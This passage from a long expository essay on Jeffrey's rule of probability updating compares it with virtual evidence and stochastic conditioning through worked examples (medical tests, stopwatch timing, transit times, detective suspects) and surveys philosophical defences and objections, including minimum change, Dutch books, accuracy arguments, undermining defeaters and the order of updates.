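The first setting makes the disagreement look larger than it would usually be. It satisfies the variance condition, since the prior predictive variance is 5 and the report's variance is 4. If Jeffrey's rule were right for the instrument, the centres of its reports would therefore have a variance of 1 and lie around −10. A report centred on 2 is 12 standard deviations away, so such an instrument would in practice never produce it. A report centred on −9 would be ordinary, and the posterior means would then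 be −9.20 under Jeffrey's rule and −9.56 under virtual evidence.

In the second experiment, the student with the stopwatch times a ball falling 1 metre to estimate the gravitational acceleration g, which has a uniform prior from 8 to 12 metres per second squared. The model predicts a fall time of √(2/g) seconds, with an error of 0.005 seconds for air resistance and other neglected effects. The stopwatch shows 0.43 seconds, whereas a perfect measurement at the true g of about 9.81 would show 0.45. Munk and colleagues stipulate that the student is equally likely to press the button too early or too late, with a standard deviation of 0.025 seconds, so virtual evidence is the appropriate treatment.

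Under virtual evidence, the posterior for g has a mean of about 10.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the true value is within one standard deviation of the mean. Stochastic conditioning treats 0.43 as an exact reading and gives a mean of about 10.8 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The true value is then about four standard deviations away, and the student would confidently reject it because of a timing error of a fiftieth of a second.

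Munk and colleagues found that Jeffrey's rule also covers the true value well. To apply it, they reversed the error model, giving the true time the distribution N(0.43, 0.025²). They checked this distribution against their variance condition, which it narrowly meets because its variance, 0.000625, is below the prior predictive variance of the time, about 0.0007. An error of 0.03 seconds would have failed, since its variance is 0.0009.

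But the variance condition is necessary, not sufficient, and this report fails Diaconis and Zabell's bound on the ratio of new probability to old. About 2.3% of the reported distribution lies below 0.38 seconds. A ball could fall that fast only if g were at least about 13.9, and the prior stops at 12, so the model gives such times a probability of roughly one in ten billion. For still shorter times the ratio grows without limit, so no evidence about the fall could have produced this opinion by conditioning.

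The misfit also distorts the estimate of g. About 19% of the report's probability lies below 0.408 seconds, the time the model predicts for the largest possible g, 12. Jeffrey's rule still assigns that probability to possible values of g, and it collects just below 12. The posterior covers the true value largely because it is wide, and its bulge at the upper limit comes from the edge of the prior, not from the student's measurements.

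The third experiment simulates a planet based on Kepler-90g, which passes in front of its star about every 210 days. Astronomers usually study such planets by first estimating the time of each passage, or transit, from the dips in the star's brightness, and then fitting an orbit to those times. Munk and colleagues simulated seven transits, gave each measured time an error of 20 minutes, and allowed 10 minutes for faults in the orbital model. Their prior for the orbital period was 210 days, plus or minus one day. They stipulated that the transit times were type I, which made Jeffrey's rule the correct one to use.

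The separate posteriors for the shape and orientation of the orbit agreed under all three rules. For the period, Jeffrey's rule gave a significantly different posterior from the other two.

This result is puzzling because the prior on the period is about 70 times as wide as the 20-minute error, so Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence should nearly agree. If the errors are independent and the transits are evenly spaced, a straight-line fit through the seven times gives the period with a standard error equal to the error in each time divided by √28. Both rules combine the 20 minutes and the 10 minutes into an error of 22.4 minutes per transit, which makes the period uncertain by about 4.2 minutes. Stochastic conditioning keeps only the 10 minutes, which gives 1.9 minutes, so its result should differ from the other two. Munk and colleagues approximated the posteriors with a general-purpose sampling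 program, which may account for some of the difference they saw, because a posterior a few minutes wide is hard to find in a prior that spans days.

The stipulation is also open to question. Munk and colleagues say that Jeffrey's rule would usually apply when the uncertainty comes from external data, though researchers more often use virtual evidence. For transit times, virtual evidence looks right. The first stage typically estimates each time from the brightness data without using the orbital prior. If it also treats all times within the search window as equally probable beforehand, the distribution it reports is proportional to the likelihood of the brightness data, as virtual evidence requires. That distribution would be a final opinion about the transit time only if the first stage had already taken the orbital model into account.

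## Arguments for and against keeping conditional probabilities fixed

Suppose the doctor's final opinion is that the strip is 80% likely to be positive. Many joint distributions of disease and strip result fit that opinion, and together they allow any probability of disease from 0 to 1. Jeffrey's rule selects the one that keeps the probability of disease given each result at its old value. Its defenders have appealed to minimum change, betting losses, axioms and accuracy. Its critics have found cases in which the evidence should have changed those conditional probabilities.

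### The smallest change

One defence of Jeffrey's rule is a short proof from three premises: the new probabilities of y must be q, the reasoner should otherwise change their opinions as little as possible, and KL divergence is the right measure of how much those opinions have changed.

Let r(x, y) be any joint distribution that gives y the probabilities q(y). Each joint probability is a conditional probability times the probability of y, so the logarithm of the ratio of new to old splits in two:

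log [r(x, y) / p(x, y)] = log [q(y) / p(y)] + log [r(x|y) / p(x|y)]

Averaging both sides over r gives

D(r‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)] + Σ q(y) D(r(x|y)‖p(x|y))

The first sum is the same for every candidate r, because it contains only the old and new probabilities of y. The second sum is an average of divergences, none of which can be negative. It reaches its minimum of zero only if r(x|y) = p(x|y) for every y with positive weight, which is rigidity. Jeffrey's distribution is therefore the unique candidate closest to the prior.

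The second premise is harder to defend than the proof. In the earlier example of the faulty batch, whose strips carry no information about the patient, the correct opinion is 0.182 nats from the prior, but applying Jeffrey's rule to the strip alone gives a wrong opinion that is only 0.154 nats away. A defender can reply that the doctor also learned about the batch, and that this should restrict the candidate opinions too. That is fair, but before minimising anything, someone must then decide what the doctor learned, and this decision determines whether the conditional probabilities stay fixed.

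The update depends on the choice of measure as well. Jeffrey's distribution also minimises the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities, and the largest difference in the probability of any event, though other distributions tie with it on the second measure. It does not minimise ordinary Euclidean distance. Naudts (2019), in *Update of prior probabilities by minimal divergence*, likewise obtained different updates from the Hellinger distance and from a measure based on squared differences. Giffin (2008), in *Maximum Entropy*, derives Jeffrey's rule from relative entropy, which is KL divergence with the sign reversed, and argues that a consistency requirement rules out rivals such as the Rényi and Tsallis entropies. He requires that a reasoner reach the same conclusions about independent systems whether they treat them together or separately.

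### Bets that guarantee a loss

The betting defence assumes that a person's probabilities fix the prices at which they would buy or sell a bet. It also assumes that a policy for changing those probabilities is irrational if it leads the person to accept a series of bets that must lose money overall. Such a series is called a Dutch book, and it is dynamic if the person accepts some of the bets before the change and some after.

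Brad Armendt argued in 1980 that people who depart from Jeffrey's rule are open to a dynamic Dutch book, and Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that people who follow it are not. Trpin writes in *Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2019) that the bookmaker needs to know only as much as the victim.

The medical test shows how such a book can work. The doctor's probability of disease given a positive strip is 0.1059. Suppose that the doctor plans to raise it to 0.15 after glimpsing the strip, whatever the glimpse is like. A bookmaker who knows the plan makes three trades:

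1. Before the glimpse, the bookmaker buys from the doctor, for £10.59, a ticket that pays £100 if the patient is ill. If the strip turns out negative, the doctor refunds the price and the bet is off.
2. Also before the glimpse, the bookmaker sells the doctor a ticket for £1.87 that pays £4.41 if the strip is positive.
3. After the glimpse, the bookmaker sells the doctor a ticket on the same terms as the first, for £15.

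The doctor considers each price fair at the time. If a clear reading later shows that the strip is positive, the two tickets on the disease cancel out, but the doctor has spent a net £4.41 on them. The other ticket pays £4.41 but cost £1.87, so the doctor loses £1.87 overall. If the strip is negative, both disease tickets are called off and the doctor again loses £1.87.

The bookmaker wins because the doctor's change to the probability of disease given a positive strip was foreseeable and nothing in the glimpse justified it. The doctor who hears about the faulty batch also changes this probability, from 0.106 to 0.05, but the bookmaker could exploit that only by knowing beforehand that the news would come. The doctor's fair price is £5, both before and after the news, for a ticket that is valid only if the strip is positive and the batch is faulty.

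The bets therefore give a reason not to change conditional probabilities arbitrarily, but no reason to keep them fixed when the experience bears on them. Trpin restricts the argument to cases where rigidity holds. In those cases, the law of total probability already yields Jeffrey's rule. The betting theorem adds a penalty for ignoring the rule but doesn't help anyone decide whether rigidity holds in their case.

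### Leaving alone what the evidence does not mention

Dietrich, List and Bradley (2012), in *A Joint Characterization of Belief Revision Rules*, object to defences based on distance because these need different distance measures for different rules. Their own defence uses two axioms. They represent an experience as the set of opinions it allows, so the blurred strip becomes the set of all distributions that give "positive" a probability of 0.8. Responsiveness requires the new opinion to belong to this set. Conservativeness requires the reasoner to keep every conditional probability that the experience does not constrain.

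The argument depends on what "silent" means. Dietrich and colleagues first consider a weak definition, under which an experience is silent on a probability if it allows that probability to take any value. For the blurred strip, this leads to a contradiction. A probability of 0.8 for "positive" is compatible with any probability of disease, so the doctor would have to keep that probability at 0.05. It is also compatible with any probability of disease given a positive strip and given a negative one, so the doctor would have to keep those at 0.1059 and 0.0087. But together with the 0.8, those two numbers imply a disease probability of 0.0864 instead of 0.05. Dietrich and colleagues prove that this definition fails in general for experiences of Jeffrey's kind if there are at least three possibilities.

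Dietrich and colleagues therefore adopt a stronger definition. An experience is silent on a conditional probability if that probability could still take any value after the reasoner had fixed all the independent parts of the opinion. This is true of the probability of disease given a positive strip, because we can fix the share of positive strips at 0.8, and everything about patients with negative strips, and still choose any share of ill patients among the positives. It is not true of the overall probability of disease. Once we fix how often ill and healthy patients test positive, changing the number of ill patients normally changes the share of positive strips, which has to remain at 0.8. The axioms therefore keep the probability of disease given each strip result fixed and allow the prevalence to change. They prove that Jeffrey's rule is the only one that satisfies both axioms for this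 kind of experience.

The same axioms cover other kinds of evidence. Suppose the doctor learns that the test's sensitivity is 95%, not 90%. This gives no information about the prevalence, so the probability of disease stays at 5% and the prior predictive probability of a positive strip rises from 0.425 to 0.4275. A single principle thus yields ordinary conditioning, Jeffrey's rule and a rule for new conditional probabilities.

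As a justification of rigidity, though, this argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. Dietrich and colleagues say that one may read conservativeness as a unified rigidity condition. The axioms also assume that the experience conveyed only the 0.8. A doctor who learns about the faulty batch has had a different experience, which also bears on the probability of disease given a positive strip.

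### A different rule from squared error

An argument from accuracy should avoid this circularity, because it starts from the aim of having opinions close to the truth. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, measure the inaccuracy of an opinion by its squared distance from the truth, where the truth gives probability 1 to what is the case and 0 to everything else. They say that after an uncertain observation, the reasoner should adopt the opinion that agrees with q and has the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated with the old probabilities.

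The result is not Jeffrey's rule. Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probabilities of all combinations with the same y by one factor. Under squared error, the reasoner adds one number to all of them:

p′(x, y) = p(x, y) + d(y), or zero if the sum is negative

The number d(y) is whatever makes the new probabilities for that y add up to q(y).

In Leitgeb and Pettigrew's example, someone sees a distant figure who must be Paul (male, blond), Jeff (male, black-haired) or Taj (female, black-haired). Another look lowers the probability that the figure is male from 5/6 to 1/2.

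| | Before | Jeffrey's rule | Squared-error rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| Jeff | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Taj | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Expected inaccuracy | | 0.780 | 0.778 |

Jeffrey's rule keeps the ratio of Paul to Jeff at 2:3, while the squared-error rule keeps the difference between them at 1/6. The gain in expected accuracy is tiny. Leitgeb and Pettigrew give the last figure as 35/54 (0.648), but the terms of their sum add up to 7/9.

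The two rules differ much more in the medical test. With "positive" at 0.8, the squared-error rule adds 0.1875 to both combinations that include a positive strip, which raises "disease, positive" from 0.045 to 0.2325. "Disease, negative" drops to zero, so the total probability of disease is also 0.2325. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.0864, and even a clearly positive strip would raise the probability only to 0.106.

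If the doctor becomes 99.9% sure that the strip is positive, the squared-error rule gives a disease probability of 0.332. If the doctor becomes certain and rules out a negative strip, Leitgeb and Pettigrew recommend ordinary conditioning, which gives 0.106. They defend this jump by arguing that certainty removes possibilities from consideration, whereas near-certainty keeps them, so inaccuracy in those possibilities still counts in the average. They also mention as an advantage that their rule, unlike Jeffrey's, can raise a probability from zero.

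In *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, Levinstein considers the squared-error rule irrational. In his example, an observer is almost certain that the car behind a door is blue rather than red, and that ghosts don't exist, and treats the two questions as independent. The door opens, and the observer becomes 99% sure that the car is red. Under the squared-error rule, the probability of ghosts rises from 0.0005 to about 0.47. If the observer had become certain that the car was red, it would have stayed at 0.0005. Jeffrey's rule leaves it at 0.0005 in both cases.

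Leitgeb and Pettigrew had anticipated part of this dispute. They allow a reasoner to treat rigidity as a constraint alongside q, in which case the most accurate opinion is the one Jeffrey's rule gives. In their view, the two rules solve different problems, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer either. Levinstein objects that adding rigidity is ad hoc, and that someone who cares about accuracy shouldn't accept an opinion they expect to be less accurate just to preserve certain relationships between propositions.

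Instead, he replaces squared error with the logarithmic score, which penalises an opinion by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The expected penalty of an opinion r is then a constant plus D(p‖r), the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one in the minimum-change proof. It splits in a similar way:

D(p‖r) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)] + Σ p(y) D(p(x|y)‖r(x|y))

Again, only the second sum depends on the choice of r, and it is zero when the conditional probabilities stay fixed. The accuracy argument therefore supports Jeffrey's rule under one measure of accuracy and counts against it under another.

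Levinstein's example is a good reason to reject the squared-error rule. But he chooses between the accuracy measures by looking at the updates they produce, so accuracy gives Jeffrey's rule little support it didn't already have. He also grants that there is something odd about judging a new opinion by old probabilities that the evidence has made obsolete. Accuracy arguments for ordinary conditioning have difficulties too. *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* (2021) reports that none of the measures in the literature can justify both conditioning and the laws of probability, though some justify the first and others the second.

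### The red light

Jeffrey's rule keeps independent questions independent, which is an advantage in the ghost example. In 2009 Jonathan Weisberg argued that this is a fault in some ordinary cases of perception.

Someone glances at a cloth that looks red and becomes fairly confident that it is red. Later they learn that the room had a red light, which would make almost any cloth look red. They should then lose the confidence they gained from the glance. Philosophers call such news an undermining defeater, because it removes the support for a belief without being evidence for the opposite.

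Let R mean that the cloth is red and L that the light is red. Before the glance the two are independent, since people don't choose light bulbs to match their cloth. If the reasoner then applies Jeffrey's rule to the partition "red" and "not red", rigidity gives

p′(L|R) = p(L|R) = p(L)

p′(L|not R) = p(L|not R) = p(L)

The light is equally probable whether or not the cloth is red, so its overall probability is still p(L). Bayes's rule then gives

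p′(R|L) = p′(L|R) p′(R) / p′(L) = p′(R)

Learning about the red light therefore has no effect on the reasoner's confidence that the cloth is red.

Suppose the cloth is red with probability 0.5 and the light is red with probability 0.1. A red cloth always looks red, and any cloth looks red in red light. In white light, a cloth of another colour looks red at a quick glance one time in six. The last column of the table shows the probabilities after conditioning on the cloth having looked red. The column before it shows the result of applying Jeffrey's rule to the cloth's colour, with the same final probability of 0.8 that the cloth is red.

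| | Before | Jeffrey's rule on colour | Conditioning on the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cloth, red light | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Red cloth, white light | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Other cloth, red light | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Other cloth, white light | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Probability of a red cloth | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The same, after learning that the light is red | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Conditioning and Jeffrey's rule give the same probability that the cloth is red until the news about the light arrives. That probability should then return to 0.5, but under Jeffrey's rule it stays at 0.8. A cloth that looks red is also slight evidence of a red light. Before the news arrives, conditioning therefore raises the probability of a red light from 0.10 to 0.16, but Jeffrey's rule leaves it at 0.10.

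Virtual evidence doesn't avoid the problem if the reasoner attaches the likelihoods to the colour alone, because it then satisfies rigidity too.

Weisberg offered the argument to explain a dilemma. He claimed that users of Jeffrey's rule can't both let background beliefs affect the force of an experience and make the order of experiences irrelevant. The first demand is confirmational holism, the view that no experience supports a belief by itself. David Christensen had pressed this demand against Bayesians in 1992. In the example, the same glance should leave an observer 80% sure of a red cloth if they know nothing about the light, 86% if they already know that it is white, and 50% if they know that it is red. Jeffrey's rule starts from the 80, 86 or 50, so the reasoner has already taken background beliefs into account, as Christensen wanted, before applying the rule.

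### What the replies cost

Most of the replies deny that the reasoner should have applied the rule to "red" and "not red". Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, points out that rigidity clearly fails on that partition. The table confirms this. The probability of a red light given a cloth of another colour should rise from 0.1 to 0.4, because a red light would explain why the cloth looked red. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* also says the argument relies on an unjustified premise.

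Wagner argues that Jeffrey's rule allows later news to undermine a belief if the partition is suitable. In the example, we can find the partition from the ratios of new to old probabilities in the last column. The ratio is 1.6 for three of the combinations and 0.27 for "other cloth, white light". So the coarsest partition that works has two cells, one for a cloth of another colour in white light and one for everything else. If the reasoner lowers the probability of the first cell from 0.45 to 0.12, Jeffrey's rule reproduces the whole column, including the return to 0.5.

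The drawback is that the reasoner has to think of the red light before looking. Tinted glasses, a faulty camera or a drug that affects colour vision could also undermine the judgement. With ten such possibilities, each either present or absent, the colour question alone has 2,048 combinations, and any defeater the reasoner leaves out brings back the original problem. Forming a direct opinion about "another colour in white light" is also unnatural. Most people would work out the 0.12 by asking how likely the cloth was to look red in each case, which is ordinary conditioning.

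Another reply is therefore to include the experience in the model and condition on it. In a Bayesian network, the node for the look of the cloth would have incoming arrows from the colour and the light. This gives the right answer for every defeater in the network, but it requires a likelihood ratio for the experience across every combination of circumstances, here 6:6:6:1.

Dietrich and colleagues explain why that may be too demanding. They imagine a sprinter who feels an overwhelming strength before an Olympic race and raises the probability of winning gold from 25% to 75%. The problem of unanticipated knowledge arises again here, because the sprinter may never have felt anything like it before and so may have had no prior probability for the feeling. The number of events also grows exponentially with the number of experiences the model must include. Neither problem is serious for a scanner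 with a known set of signals and faults.

Miller, a philosopher at Rice University, accepts that conditioning can't create a dependence between the colour and the light, but replies that conditioning is only one part of the Bayesian account of perceptual learning and that the other part needn't preserve independence. This protects the rule by moving the difficulty to the other part, where the reasoner has to connect the glance with the light.

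Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, concedes more to Weisberg. He traces the failure to evidence whose content depends on which background theory is true. For example, a glance is informative about a cloth in white light but not in red light. He argues that neither conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule covers such evidence, and proposes a new rule that does. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg’s Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that there is any problem for Jeffrey's rule or for two rival theories of uncertain belief that Weisberg had also criticised.

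Wagner is right that, mathematically, Weisberg's case violates the rule's condition. But the case closely resembles the example Jeffrey used to introduce the rule, in which someone sees a cloth by candlelight. If a reasoner can't safely apply the rule to the colours of that cloth, then rigidity on the obvious partition is a much stronger assumption than it seemed. The assumption is safest when nothing the reasoner might later learn about the conditions of observation would change how much evidence the experience provided.

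### Forty uncertain looks

Trpin objects to the rule even in cases where rigidity holds. In one example, a microbiologist, Freya, examines a sample that contains one of two bacterial strains. A certain characteristic is present in 75% of the parts of a sample of strain A and in every part of a sample of strain B. Freya starts by giving each strain a probability of one half, and the sample is in fact strain B. She inspects 40 different parts, and each time she ends up 70% sure that the characteristic is present.

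Trpin calls these observations non-misleading, because each time Freya is more confident of the truth than of its opposite. Yet Jeffrey's rule eventually makes her 99% sure of strain A. Before the first inspection, she expects to find the characteristic with probability 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875. The inspection leaves her only 70% sure that it is present, so the rule raises the probability of strain A, in which the characteristic is less common. That probability rises to 0.6 after one inspection, 0.8 after five and 0.89 after ten.

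Even if Freya starts out 99% sure of strain B, the true strain, two inspections reduce this to 53%. Trpin proves that when the final opinion is no higher than the lowest likelihood, here 0.75, the strain with that likelihood always gains probability, whatever the priors. If her opinion is constant at c, between 0.75 and 1, the probability of strain B approaches (c − 0.75)/0.25. She would have to be more than 87.5% sure at every inspection for the true strain to end up more probable than the other.

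The result also holds with more than two strains and with varying confidence. Trpin considers five strains, in which the characteristic is present in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of parts, and makes the 100% strain the true one. Freya is alternately 90% and 60% sure that the characteristic is present. Her confidence averages 75%, and after 250 inspections she is 99% sure of the 75% strain. If her confidence instead varies at random between 70% and 80%, she reaches the same false conclusion, but only after about 6,850 inspections.

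One objection is that the observations were misleading after all. Freya's odds on the characteristic were 7:1 before the first inspection and 7:3 afterwards. If she reasoned correctly, what she saw must have been three times as probable from a part without the characteristic as from a part with it. Forty such inspections would then be evidence for strain A. On this view, she had a long run of bad luck, which no rule can protect against.

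Trpin replies that whether evidence is misleading shouldn't depend on the observer's prior expectations. He adds a case in which every observation helps. A die has either six blue faces or four blue and two red. It is in fact the all-blue die, so it always lands blue. The observer is 70% sure of blue after each roll and starts with a probability of only 0.01 for the all-blue die. Each observation raises that probability, but it never goes above 0.1. At 0.1, the observer already expects blue with probability 0.7, so another observation made with 70% confidence has no effect.

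These cases look damaging because the 70% is ambiguous. Trpin suggests that Freya may be stuck at this figure because of her instrument. If so, the figure describes the instrument's signal rather than her overall opinion, and she should treat it as virtual evidence with a ratio of 7:3. The likelihood of each signal is then 0.7 for strain B and 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6 for strain A, so every inspection favours strain B by 7 to 6.

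| Inspections | Probability of strain B, Jeffrey's rule | Probability of strain B, virtual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.998 |

After the first signal, Freya would be 94% sure that the characteristic was present, not 70%.

Trpin's argument requires that she could foresee always ending up 70% sure. Her opinions would then also violate Huttegger's averaging condition, because she expects to find the characteristic with probability 0.875, and opinions that are all 0.7 can't average to 0.875. Conditioning in a larger model couldn't have produced them. Trpin's examples give good reason to be cautious about using raw confidence levels in Jeffrey's rule, but they don't show that the rule fails for opinions that already take the prior into account.

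Trpin discusses a similar remedy, letting observations be "theory-laden". He describes three people who see the same die in a murky photograph, where it looks equally likely to be red or blue. Beforehand, one was 99.9% sure that all the faces were red, another was 99.9% sure that all were blue, and the third was almost sure that there were three of each. If all three now assign 50% to red, the first two abandon a near-certainty because of a photograph that gave no evidence for either color. It seems more reasonable for each to keep their old opinion, which means that the same photograph should lead to different values of q.

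He finds this promising but worries that if reasoners may adjust q, or decline to use the rule, whenever the result looks wrong, then the rule can never be at fault and gives no guidance. Protecting strongly held opinions would also protect false ones. For example, someone 99% sure of the die with two red faces could dismiss every glimpse that counted against it. The worry is justified when people adjust q by feel, but it is much weaker when they know the likelihood ratio, because Bayes's rule then determines how far the same photograph should move each of the three.

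## Whether the order of updates matters

Learning A and then B by ordinary conditioning gives the same probabilities as learning B and then A, because both orders condition on A and B together. Two updates commute if either order gives the same final probabilities. Updates by Jeffrey's rule often don't commute, and several philosophers have counted this against it.

### One partition, then two

Suppose the doctor glances at the blurred strip and becomes 80% sure that it is positive, then looks again under a different lamp and ends up 60% sure. Jeffrey's rule puts the probability of disease at 0.086 after the first look. After the second look it gives

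0.6 × 0.1059 + 0.4 × 0.0087 = 0.067

which is exactly what it would have given without the first look. Each update keeps the probability of disease given each result and replaces the weights, so the latest report overwrites all the earlier ones. If the two reports had come in the opposite order, the doctor would have finished at 0.086. The overwriting does no harm if 0.6 is the doctor's opinion after both looks, because the first look has already contributed to it. If 0.6 describes the second look alone, the doctor has thrown the first one away.

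When the reports concern different partitions, updating on the later one may leave unchanged the probabilities that the earlier one gave to its own partition. In an example from Diaconis and Zabell, a detective first becomes 80% sure that the culprit is left-handed, then 70% sure that the culprit is a woman. Suppose there are four equally likely suspects, one for each combination of handedness and sex. The report on handedness raises both left-handed suspects from 0.25 to 0.4 and lowers the other two to 0.1. The culprit is still as likely to be a woman as a man, so the report on sex multiplies the women's probabilities by 1.4 and the men's by 0.6. The left-handed woman finishes at 0.56, the left-handed man at 0.24, the right-handed woman at 0.14 and the right-handed man at 0.06. The opposite order gives the same four probabilities, and in both cases the culprit ends up 80% likely to be left-handed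 and 70% likely to be a woman.

Suppose instead that handedness and sex are related in the prior, with the left-handed woman and the right-handed man starting at 0.4 each and the other two suspects at 0.1 each.

| | Before | Handedness, then sex | Sex, then handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-handed woman | 0.4 | 0.659 | 0.723 |
| Left-handed man | 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.077 |
| Right-handed woman | 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.074 |
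| Right-handed man | 0.4 | 0.150 | 0.126 |
| Probability of left-handed | 0.5 | 0.809 | 0.800 |
| Probability of a woman | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.796 |

The culprit is almost twice as likely to be a left-handed man under one order of updates as under the other. After both updates, the probabilities match the last report exactly but no longer match the earlier one. The mismatch is larger when the report about sex comes first, because raising the probability of a left-handed culprit to 0.8 also raises the probability of a woman from 0.7 to nearly 0.8.

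Diaconis and Zabell proved that the two updates commute exactly when neither changes the probabilities of the other's partition, a condition they call Jeffrey independence. A short calculation shows why. Let a stand for handedness and b for sex, with reported probabilities e(a) and f(b). Write p₁(b) for the probability of b after the handedness report alone, and p₂(a) for the probability of a after the report on sex alone. The final probability of a combination is then

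handedness first: p(a, b) × [e(a) / p(a)] × [f(b) / p₁(b)]

sex first: p(a, b) × [f(b) / p(b)] × [e(a) / p₂(a)]

If these are equal for every combination, then p₂(a)/p(a) = p₁(b)/p(b). The left side depends only on a and the right side only on b, so both must equal a single constant. Probabilities add up to 1 before and after an update, so the constant is 1 and neither report has changed the probabilities on the other's partition.

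This proof assumes that every combination is possible and that no reported probability is zero. When the two partitions are the same, most combinations are impossible. Two identical reports then commute, even though each changes the other's probabilities.

If handedness and sex are independent under the prior, the updates give the same result in either order, whatever probabilities the reports contain. Jeffrey independence is a weaker condition because it concerns only the probabilities actually reported. With partitions of more than two categories, the effects of a report can cancel out. For example, even if older suspects tend to be heavier, a report that moves probability from the middle-aged suspects equally to the young and the old may leave the distribution of weight unchanged.

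### Repeating the updates until both reports hold

A detective who wants the probability of a left-handed culprit to be 0.8 and the probability of a woman to be 0.7 can repeat the two updates. After the first round, updating on handedness and then on sex, the probability of a left-handed culprit is 0.809. The detective resets it to 0.8, then resets the probability of a woman to 0.7. After this second round, the probability of a left-handed culprit is 0.802, and the error continues to shrink with further rounds. This method is called iterative proportional fitting. Statisticians have long used it to estimate the cells of a table when they know the row and column totals.

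The alternation in this example ends at 0.656 for the left-handed woman, 0.144 for the left-handed man, 0.044 for the right-handed woman and 0.156 for the right-handed man, whichever report the detective starts with. We can find these numbers without repeating the updates. Each update multiplies the probabilities of both suspects of one handedness, or both of one sex, by the same factor, so it can't change the product of the first and last probabilities divided by the product of the middle two. That ratio is 16 in the prior, and only one distribution has the same ratio and totals of 0.8 for the left-handed suspects and 0.7 for the women.

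In general, as Peng and colleagues explain, the procedure converges if some distribution satisfies all the reports and no report gives weight to something the current distribution rules out. It converges to the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the prior among those that satisfy every report. Similarly, a single Jeffrey update gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the prior among those that satisfy a single report.

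Peng and colleagues also show that converting the reports into likelihood ratios beforehand doesn't ensure that both reports hold. In their example, a network of four two-valued variables gives B a probability of 0.44 and C a probability of 0.45, and the reports put B at 0.7 and C at 0.3. Applying the likelihood ratios calculated from each report alone gives the same result in either order, but B ends at 0.712 and C at 0.279, so neither report holds. Recalculating the ratio for C after the update on B brings C to 0.3 but leaves B at 0.710. Their algorithm repeats this recalculation, and after four iterations both reports hold. The final ratio for B is about 2.8:1, slightly weaker than the 3:1 it would need alone, because the report on C also raises the probability of B.

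The procedure has no solution when no distribution fits all the reports. Suppose none of the suspects is a left-handed man. A left-handed culprit must then be a woman, so the probability of a woman can't be 0.7 if the probability of a left-handed culprit is 0.8. If the other three suspects start out equally probable, alternating between the two updates drives the right-handed woman's probability towards zero, and the left-handed woman's probability ends up switching between 0.8 and 0.7 forever.

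Peng and colleagues review several ways to break such a cycle. Averaging the distributions in the cycle is simple, but the result may depend on the order of the reports. Another method moves only part of the way towards each report, in gradually smaller steps, but if the steps shrink too fast, earlier reports have more influence. An algorithm by Vomlel weights each report by its credibility and minimises the weighted sum of the KL divergences from the reports. With equal weights, the left-handed woman would get 0.75 and the right-handed man 0.25. Peng and colleagues' own method also adjusts the reports, pulling each one towards the current distribution until the conflict disappears. They prove that it converges for two reports and conjecture that it does for more.

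Whether a reasoner should do any of this depends on what the reports describe. Peng and colleagues treat the reports as true observations of distributions, all of which the final opinion should preserve. Chan and Darwiche argued that updates on "all things considered" reports need not commute. The first view fits when the detective has considered all the evidence and settled on both 0.8 and 0.7, since both numbers then constrain one new opinion and their order doesn't matter. But if the 0.8 was yesterday's opinion and today's evidence about the culprit's sex also bears on handedness, the detective has no reason to restore the 0.8.

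### Holding the strength of the evidence fixed

In the altered example, both orders use the numbers 0.8 and 0.7, but that does not mean the detective learned the same things in each. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, calls this inference profoundly mistaken. A new probability reflects the old evidence as well as the new, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already explained in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s.

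Field proposed in 1978 that the strength of the evidence should stay fixed instead. In a simplified notation that drops his logarithms, an experience bearing on a proposition E has a strength β, and the new probability is

p′(E) = β p(E) / [β p(E) + p(not E)]

The other probabilities then follow by Jeffrey's rule. The formula multiplies the odds on E by β, so β plays the same role as the likelihood ratio in virtual evidence. Because multiplication is commutative, the order of two such updates never matters. If the reports about the suspects have strengths of 4:1 and 7:3, the probability that the culprit is the left-handed woman is 0.783 in either order. The culprit is then left-handed with probability 0.867 and a woman with probability 0.832. Both figures are higher than the reported 0.8 and 0.7 because, under this prior, evidence that the culprit is left-handed is also evidence that the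 culprit is a woman, and vice versa.

Field interpreted his parameter as the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. In 1980 Daniel Garber objected that the same stimulus, repeated often enough, would then make the observer certain. If a faint glimpse of a cloth favours green by 1.5 to 1, an observer who starts out 50% confident that it is green would be 60% confident after one glimpse, 98% after ten and 99.97% after twenty. But someone who looks twenty times at the same cloth, from the same place and in the same poor light, learns hardly more than from the first look.

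The objection refutes Field's interpretation but not his formula. If the second look was bound to resemble the first, then given the first, it was about equally probable whether the cloth was green or blue, so its strength is close to 1:1. Twenty looks should be assigned a strength of 1.5 each only if their errors were independent. Wagner thinks that Garber's example unfortunately led philosophers to ignore Field's analysis, which doesn't need any claim about physical stimuli.

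Wagner supplied such a version in 2002, in which learning is identical when the Bayes factors are identical. The Bayes factor of an update is the new odds on one value against another, divided by the old odds. His theorem is about two reasoners with the same prior. One makes a Jeffrey update on handedness and then one on sex, and the other updates in the reverse order. If both reasoners have the same Bayes factors for handedness and the same Bayes factors for sex, their final probabilities agree.

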